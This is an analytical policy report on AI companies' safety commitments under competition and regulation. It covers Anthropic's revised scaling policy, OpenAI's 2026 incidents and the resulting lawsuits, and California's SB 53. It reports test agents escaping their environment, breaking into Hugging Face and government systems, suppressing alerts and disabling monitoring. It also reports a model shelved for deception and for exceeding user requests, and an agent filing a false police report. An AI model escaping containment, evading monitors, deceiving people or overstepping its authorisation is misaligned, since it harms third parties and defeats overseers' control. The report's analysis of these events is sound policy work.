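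In the study by Wang and colleagues, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developing frontier AI safely, scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the other companies. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. These differences alone don't show that joining an industry body or making a promise early leads companies to behave better.

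However, six of the first seven signatories are also the Forum's only members in the study. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average of the companies that signed later. That score doesn't support the idea that signing early explains the difference in scores, though one company can't settle the question.

Forum membership also earned points directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence for two indicators on sharing information with other companies. Those points explain only a small part of the gap between members and non-members, which would shrink from about 34 percentage points to just over 30 without the two indicators.

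Most of the gap probably comes from which companies join the Forum. Its members include the leading American developers, which build the kind of model the promises covered. They also have more staff to write safety documents, which helps them in a study based on public documents. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. For example, a company that was already red-teaming its models in June 2023 had to change very little when it promised in July to do so.

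The dirtier chemical firms were the ones that joined Responsible Care, but King and Lenox could partly correct for this because their emissions data began before the programme did. There is no similar record of what AI companies were doing before they signed their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, which would help, though companies would have an incentive to exaggerate.

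The effect of regulation is even harder to judge from these reviews. They give fairly strong evidence that some companies broke clear promises, such as the Seoul deadline, when no one could penalize them. But no developer works under strict regulation, so the reviews can't show that the lack of it caused companies to break their promises.

The AI Safety Index does not offer a good comparison between companies under stricter and looser regulation. Its lowest-ranked company, Mistral, is based in France, where the EU AI Act applies, but the European Commission could not yet enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models when the index came out in July 2026. Those duties also apply to OpenAI and Anthropic when they sell in Europe, so the location of a company's headquarters is a poor guide to how strictly the law treats it.

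## Promises changed or tested under competitive pressure

Compliance reviews can show that a company dropped or broke a promise, but they rarely show why. A few cases offer better evidence of the reasons, because the company explained its decision or employees described it to reporters. Each case raises the question of whether a binding rule covering every developer would have changed the outcome.

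### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with higher levels for models with more dangerous abilities. It defined the lower levels in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined. The central promise, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's ability to build them ran ahead of its safeguards.

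When it withdrew the pledge in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) also said it had hoped the policy would push its own staff to finish safeguards in time and encourage rivals to adopt similar policies. A model that reached a threshold would also give Anthropic evidence to persuade governments to act. Anthropic had recognized that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed those safeguards. The pledge therefore depended partly on future regulation from the start.

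Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) also had an exception, which the company later broadened. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace it to the 2023 version, where it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

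The table lists the main changes up to May 2026, mostly from the version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pledge to pause, with an exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception for careless rivals; up to six months between full rounds of tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two separate thresholds for automated AI research |
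| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No pledge to pause; new roadmap and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

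Some of the smaller changes also made the policy easier to comply with. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and the new version of the policy doubled the time allowed. Anthropic said that rushed tests were worse tests, which may well be true. In May 2025, the same month in which it first had to apply its security standard, it narrowed that standard and called the change minor. Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree to either change.

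Version 3.0 was a much larger change. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had but dropped the promise to pause if it could not build stronger ones in time. It had also planned to require itself to have security good enough to stop state-backed groups from stealing its models, but it now recommends that level of security for the whole industry instead.

Anthropic also removed a threshold that it was close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. A critic could see this as dropping a requirement just before it would have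 applied. But Anthropic had already promised to write reports on sabotage risk for its new frontier models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, so it was already doing much of what the old policy would have required.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of public document. A roadmap sets public goals for safety research and security, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic grades its own progress on them. Risk reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. An outside expert must review a report if it covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk. In February, Anthropic said that none of its models required such a review yet, but that it was already running pilots.

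Later versions strengthened the outside reviews somewhat. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request a review, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewer. Anthropic also reported meeting two of its roadmap goals and replaced one of them with more detailed targets. But no version up to July 2026 restored the pledge. Anthropic clarified only that it can still pause when it thinks it should.

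### The company's reasons

Anthropic said the main reasons for the rewrite were that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that it could not meet the strictest requirements alone.

Anthropic's example of an ambiguous threshold is biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. A regulator would have faced the same uncertain evidence, so this reason has little to do with the lack of regulation.

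The lack of a worldwide rule only partly explains why the strictest security requirements are hard to meet. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND concluded that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A worldwide rule would not have made that security possible immediately, but it could have given every developer time to work on it, which a pause by Anthropic alone would not have done.

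According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The lack of strict worldwide rules can't by itself explain why Anthropic withdrew its pledge, because those rules were also missing when it made the pledge. More laws covered frontier AI at the time of the withdrawal than when the pledge was made. By February 2026, California had a law on frontier AI and the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied, although the Commission could not yet enforce them. But the prospect of stricter rules, which Anthropic had counted on, had changed, and the pledge had become harder to keep because the thresholds at which Anthropic had promised to stop were no longer distant.

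### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts less weight on politics. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic. He says a voluntary pause was never a core aim, and that the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that laws might later require, and build agreement about the risks. He wishes the first version had not implied so strongly that Anthropic would pause regardless of what others did.

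Karnofsky also thinks the old policy distorted the company's judgment. If crossing a threshold forces a company to stop, its staff have a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross some of the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required security by then without pausing, which might last for years, or accepting restrictions that would slow the company about as much.

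Karnofsky says the rewrite was mainly a correction of design flaws, and that the poor prospects for strong regulation were already known. But he allows that things might be different if there were broad political support for slowing AI down. He also thinks some rivals would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity to raise money and recruit staff, so he doubts that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers would be better off if both held back. A rival that would rather race than join a pause has nothing to gain from an agreement, and only a binding rule could slow it down. If he is right about such rivals, the case for regulation is stronger than the prisoner's dilemma suggests.

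Critics answer that Anthropic let people believe its promise was much firmer than it was. thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that it clearly stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. To thezvi, the original rebuke sounded like an attack on anyone who questioned whether the policy was a strong commitment.

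The critics have the stronger argument. Anthropic broke no rule by revising the policy, because it had always reserved the right to do so. But the 2023 text had no general exception for careless rivals, and employees used the pledge to reassure people worried about the company's work. Anyone who took a job there or defended the company because of the pledge had good reason to think it was more than an intention.

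Yet few of these critics think Anthropic should have kept the promise simply because it had made it. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held accountable for having made the promise. thezvi preferred an open withdrawal to a quiet breach later, though he expects the withdrawal to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

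Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its pledge to pause, but came to see it more favorably. They had never thought a pause likely, partly because the pledge had an exception. If Anthropic had kept the pledge, honoring it might have made the company fall behind, and using the exception would have tempted it to play down how much risk its own models added. They concluded that admitting the constraint was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

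Two of their criticisms directly concern the cause. They think that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for it. They also list promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a very capable model. These would be a fairly small burden, and neither competition nor the lack of a law explains very well why Anthropic left them out.

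The lack of regulation probably contributed to the end of the pledge, mainly because Anthropic had designed the policy in the hope that governments would follow. Strict worldwide rules would have removed the worry about falling behind, but they would not have established whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold in biology.

### OpenAI's warnings and pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also intruded on other organisations' systems and parts of OpenAI's own network.

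*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face incident because they worried about how OpenAI was monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. In a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the employees said the company added no security measures afterwards.

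*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) lists other missed signals that OpenAI described in a technical report in August. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

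These two failures point to different causes. If the employees described the executives' reply correctly, the executives put a release date ahead of a safety concern. That is commercial pressure, and some of it surely came from rivals, since a delay matters more when a competitor may release first. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Times story, reports a similar view from Joshua Saxe, a security executive at another company. He thought OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its own systems.

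The decision in June looks more like a misjudgment. Nothing in Sabin's account suggests that the staff on call were thinking about competitors. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, a technical problem that a company without rivals could also have had. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but that it needed to improve faster.

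It isn't clear that OpenAI broke its own safety framework. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before it released a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability. It promised safeguards during development only for models at the next level, "Critical". The agents caused the damage during testing, and an unreleased internal research model did most of it. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how dangerous that model was on the company's own scale.

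The law has a similar gap. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model. A rule requiring developers to report every escape from a test environment, including those by unreleased models, might have alerted a regulator to the May sightings weeks before the intrusion. It would have helped only if OpenAI's staff had recognized that what they were seeing should be reported, and if the regulator had then acted quickly.

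OpenAI afterwards held back without an order from any regulator, which is harder to fit into the claim about missing regulation. It halted development for the first time in July, after the attack became public. *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on 18 August the company said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published the same day, reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety.

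A second halt followed in September. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing that agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to pause again.

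A few days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

These decisions were voluntary only in a narrow sense. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August, lawmakers were calling for a slowdown, and the public was paying attention. OpenAI may have acted partly to avoid something stricter, as companies do in the model by Maxwell and colleagues. OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume training, and nobody could have stopped it from resuming a day later. A company also gives up less by shelving a model if a better-behaved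 successor is nearly ready.

Marcus blames the company for making a bad choice out of greed and the government for doing nothing to stop it. The employees' account gives some support to his claim about the company. The government did do nothing, but Marcus leaves out that it would first have had to know about the warnings, which stayed inside the company until the damage was done. A strict rule without inspectors or a duty to report might have changed nothing before July.

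### Holding back without a legal order

OpenAI acted after an embarrassing incident of its own. Two other companies limited dangerous abilities without one on that scale.

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This made the model measurably worse at hacking.

Moonshot said its motive was to limit misuse. That is plausible because it lets anyone download its models' weights. It can't monitor how people use a downloaded copy or take it back, so it can't use most of the safeguards that American companies rely on. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few that still works after release, although a determined user could train some of it back in. Moonshot may also have had a political motive. In September, as Condon notes, the presidents of the United States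 and China had agreed to share information about the dangers of AI, and a Chinese model that helped hackers would have been awkward for Beijing.

Whatever its motive, Moonshot accepted a measurable loss in a competitive market without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But it still released the model, so it gave up much less than a developer would by pausing.

Anthropic limits who can use its Mythos models. In November 2026 it released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

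Anthropic had promised part of this in its scaling policy, which commits it to filters on biological and chemical weapons, with exemptions for trusted users. It had made no matching promise about hacking, and Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 of the policy no longer mentioned cyber operations at all. Companies can do more or less than their written policies require, and on hacking Anthropic did more, in the same year that it withdrew its pledge to pause.

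The arrangement also costs Anthropic less than a pause would. The company loses some customers who want the unrestricted model, but it still sells Fable to everyone else and Mythos to the organisations most likely to pay for it. Anthropic also faced some legal pressure. In June, the US government had used export controls to block foreigners from two earlier Mythos and Fable models, so Anthropic knew that the authorities might restrict access if it didn't.

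In the games described earlier, a developer that would gain little by dropping a safeguard keeps it even if its rivals don't. Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking ability, and Anthropic gave up part of a market. Both could hold back on their own because they remained among the leading developers. A long pause might make a developer lose that position.

### Executives on acting alone

The heads of AI companies often say they can't slow down alone. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company could do so without regulation. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also called for a slowdown across the industry.

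This fits the theory fairly well. A developer that holds back alone does worst in the first game, and much of the benefit of slowing down is lost in Gan's model. Executives also know things no model includes, such as how quickly customers and researchers would leave.

But an executive would also make this claim if it were false, since it is easy to make and shifts responsibility to rivals and governments. In September, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". A company that promises to slow down when its government requires it may therefore not have to for a long time.

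OpenAI's behavior in 2026 contradicts the strongest version of the claim, that no company can slow down unless its rivals do. It stopped training twice and cancelled a release without waiting for its main rivals to do the same. Anthropic's policy doesn't support that version either. In it, Anthropic says it may pause whenever it sees fit and would delay a model if it had a clear lead. A company evidently can slow down alone for weeks, but none has tried to do so for a year, so it is unclear whether one could and still remain a leading developer.

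The testimony would deserve more weight if the speakers sacrificed something by giving it. An executive who believed that only a law could make a slowdown possible would have a strong reason to support a specific bill, including the parts that would hurt the company. Developers' record of supporting such bills is mixed at best, as the history of the American state laws shows.

### From single cases to a general claim

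These cases can show that competitive pressure and a lack of regulation lead companies to weaken safety promises. Anthropic wrote that it weakened a promise partly because it expected competitors to race ahead and governments had not acted as it had hoped. This statement is much better evidence than a low score in a review because it connects the pressure to the decision. Anthropic had an interest in blaming its circumstances, but the critics who were angriest about the broken promise mostly agreed that the pressure was real.

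It is hard to know how often competition has this effect, because people hear about a promise when a company announces a change, something goes wrong, or an employee talks to a reporter. The Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, and without that story the public might have learned of the decision later or not at all. When a company quietly delays a model for safety reasons, it leaves no public record, which makes competition look more harmful than it is. There is also no record when a company never writes down a promise because it fears its rivals, and that makes competition look less harmful than it is.

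To estimate how often companies break promises under competitive pressure, researchers would need a list of every time keeping a promise would have put a company at a disadvantage, including the times the company kept it. Developers could supply most of that list from their records of decisions to train, delay or release a model, but those records are private.

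## What happened where promises became legally enforceable

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Before then, they could break those commitments without violating any law written for AI. Comparing their conduct before and after that date is about the closest anyone can get to comparing developers with and without regulation. The comparison is rough because the law took effect for all the leading American developers at once, and their models became much more capable in the same months.

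### How California turns a promise into a duty

The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its number in the state senate. A developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue has five main duties:

1. Publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.
2. Follow that framework, though the developer may change it if it publishes its reasons.
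3. Publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments.
4. Report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and warn an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
5. Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about its compliance with the framework.

SB 53 does not itself require outside testing, but a developer whose framework promises it before every major release breaks the law if it skips the test in 2026. Skipping it in 2025 would have brought some bad publicity. A rival whose framework never promised such a test can legally skip it in both years. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation.

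SB 53's supporters meant it to produce evidence more than to make companies' promises stricter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes how lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. In the meantime, SB 53 has companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check their claims. By that standard, the law could succeed without changing any promises, as long as governments learned enough from it to write better rules later.

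New York and Illinois copied this pattern, but their laws are not yet in effect, so they provide no evidence about how companies behave.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce their risks, so a company can't escape the duty by rewriting its own policy. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. When the code opened for signature in the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

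The Commission can fine a developer just for giving incomplete or misleading answers to the AI Office's requests for information. But the office sent its first requests only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how willing the Commission is to punish anyone.

### What a violation can cost

The maximum penalties differ greatly. The table shows how long a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, much less than Google's or Meta's, would take to earn each maximum. The last row covers California's much older Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation under that law.

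| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, here $600 million | 11 days |
| California, Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 4 seconds |

As in the simple game described earlier, the developer's choice depends on the expected fine. If California catches one violation in four, the expected fine under SB 53 is $250,000. This developer earns about $55 million a day. If the safeguard delayed a release by one day and that cost the developer 1% of the day's revenue, it would lose about $550,000, so skipping the safeguard would be cheaper. At the same detection rate, the expected European fine is $150 million, which could outweigh the cost of a fairly long delay.

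These figures leave out the harm to a company's reputation. They also assume a single violation, but penalties under the Unfair Competition Law grow with the number of violations. It takes 400 violations to reach $1 million, which is more likely if a court counts every customer the company misled than if it counts every accident.

### The first complaints under SB 53

The Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul signatories, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that this was the first model the company had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk.

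According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The group said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own over long periods, and that its tests had not found this ability in the model. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

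The two sides disagreed about what the framework required and what the model could do. On the model's abilities, OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of completing tasks alone. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading of the framework, the attorney general would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, which nobody yet knows how to measure well.

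OpenAI's position on the wording is weaker. The company wrote the framework and could have clarified it at any time, but it published its interpretation only when it released the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. If a developer can wait until someone accuses it of a violation to explain what its framework meant, the duty to follow the framework constrains the developer much less. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. No court has yet decided whether to interpret safety frameworks that way.

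The Midas Project made a second complaint in September, which depended much less on interpretation. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had published a new Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet its legal duties. In it, the company said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would then place the model in one of three risk tiers for each kind, with different safeguards for each tier.

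OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project found no risk tiers in the safety reports for any of them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed the models and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control, and the group's complaint came two months after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test.

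OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. If it did not assign them, immature science would be a poor excuse, because a company can assign a provisional tier and explain its doubts. OpenAI also could not blame the lack of a binding rule, since SB 53 had been in force for over eight months. The allegation therefore counts against the view that any enforceable rule would be enough to make companies keep simple promises. A court could impose up to $3 million in penalties if it treated each of the three releases as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier separately.

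Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the February violation especially embarrassing because the law requires only that a company adopt a plan of its own choice, follow it and tell the truth about it. His group can only file complaints. After the February complaint, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Neither complaint is known to have led to a penalty.

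Part of the difficulty may be a lack of expertise. Hirst and Hossain report in *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps* that the attorney general had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Few such people are available, and companies compete for them. Among the contributors to the Carnegie report, one writer now works for the California office that receives incident reports, another works for Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group works for OpenAI.

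### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it tested its models before and after the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

OpenAI's safety promises are central to the first half of the case. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, from which they could not break out and do damage. It says OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If so, the assurances were deceptive. The state has to show only that OpenAI misled people about whether it monitored its models, not that any law required it to do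 so.

The nuisance claim alleges that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet, so it doesn't depend on what the company promised.

California probably relied on older laws because of several limits in SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, but nobody was hurt. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state could perhaps have argued that this happened, but that case would have been harder to make.

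The older law also offers stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for fines, while under the older law California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from the alleged violations. The older law also covers a company's statements to its customers in general, so the state can avoid an argument about what the framework meant. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the state as saying that its laws against deceptive business practices aren't new, even if OpenAI's technology is.

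SB 53 could still matter indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful practices as well as deceptive ones, so a lawyer can use it to bring claims based on violations of other laws.

The fines may be the least important part of the case. If the court counted each of the 80 or so incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents as one violation by each of the two defendants, they would owe about $400,000 in total. If it found that OpenAI had misled 10,000 customers and counted each customer as a violation, each defendant would owe $25 million. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more than either fine, and it would be the first time a court told a leading developer how to run its experiments.

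OpenAI disputes the case. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general. Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar escapes, which makes the problem look less like one company's carelessness but does little to answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

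Even before a ruling, the investigation has shown that legal powers can reveal incidents a company does not disclose voluntarily. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to the investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. None of the reviews based on public documents could have found that gap.

Those powers have limits too. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports the accusation that the company stonewalled the investigation. If a state attorney general can't quickly get a full list of incidents, an auditor hired by the company may also struggle to get one.

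The case could also make companies more secretive. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own findings against it, including its report in October that agents used inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A competitor that never looked for such behavior, or never published what it found, would have given the state less evidence. A duty to report incidents reduces this problem by making failure to report a violation too, but California's duty did not cover the incidents in this case.

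### Other promises in court

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also relies on laws against deceptive practices and public nuisance, and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. It quotes the company's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and its assurances to parents, and alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, helped people plan shootings and gave unreliable answers. The case concerns harm to ordinary users and has little to do with capability thresholds.

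Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies unfounded claims about safety as the main charge. Iowa added a claim about the testing of autonomous agents. The states also accuse OpenAI of failing to fulfil a pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. That pledge was entirely voluntary, since it concerned the company's own research budget and no law required it.

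If the states win on that point, many other pledges could become enforceable in the same way, but that will be difficult. Laws against deception are better at punishing false descriptions of current safeguards than at making companies carry out their plans. A company's claim that it monitors its models is either true or false when made, but a pledge to spend more on safety describes a plan, and a plan that changes was not necessarily a lie. Anthropic's promise to pause was also a plan, and Anthropic withdrew it openly.

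Private groups are also using the Unfair Competition Law. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order and bases its argument on a long list of incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including one in which an agent sent the Philadelphia police a false report.

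OpenAI, which began as a charity, also accepted binding terms so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not oppose its conversion into a more conventional company. In September 2025, the attorneys general told its board that the safe deployment of AI "will be required and enforced by our respective offices", according to MLex. Under the terms agreed the following month, the new company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can require extra safeguards or halt a model's release.

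These terms apply whatever OpenAI's rivals do, and OpenAI can't remove them by publishing a new policy. In those respects they are stronger than anything SB 53 requires. OpenAI accepted them because it wanted the authorities' permission to restructure, which suggests that governments can get firm commitments when they have something to offer or withhold. But few developers are charities that need such permission. The terms also didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which involved models that were still being tested and that nobody had proposed to release.

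### Did the pledges prepare the law or delay it?

Company frameworks made California's SB 53 easier to write. Companies had already published which levels of danger would trigger which safeguards, so lawmakers did not have to decide this themselves. The law could require companies to keep publishing their frameworks and to follow them. New York and Illinois then followed California. This is roughly what Anthropic had hoped for when it wrote its first policy.

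There is also good evidence that companies used voluntary measures to argue against stricter rules. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that the White House give developers relief from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Later that year, it urged California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if the developer had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A developer can sign a code and then ignore it, so California would have been relying on others to check that developers complied. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, companies offer voluntary measures to make a law seem less necessary, and OpenAI came close to stating this strategy openly in its proposals.

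Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 and that the final version dropped provisions on safety and liability. The removal of the requirement for outside evaluators fits this pattern. The companies' positions differed, however, since Anthropic endorsed the final bill.

A federal law that overrode the states could have removed even these modest duties. In May 2025, congressional leaders considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which Congress rejected in July. A later proposal would have added a similar override to the annual defense bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* describes a letter in which 36 state attorneys general from both parties opposed that provision. The threat of such an override gives states another reason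 to sue under general consumer law, because a ban on state AI laws would probably leave laws against deceiving customers in place.

In August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face became public, OpenAI changed its position on SB 53 and asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin says no other major AI lab had yet done so. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law amended to "expand safeguards". Developers would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development.

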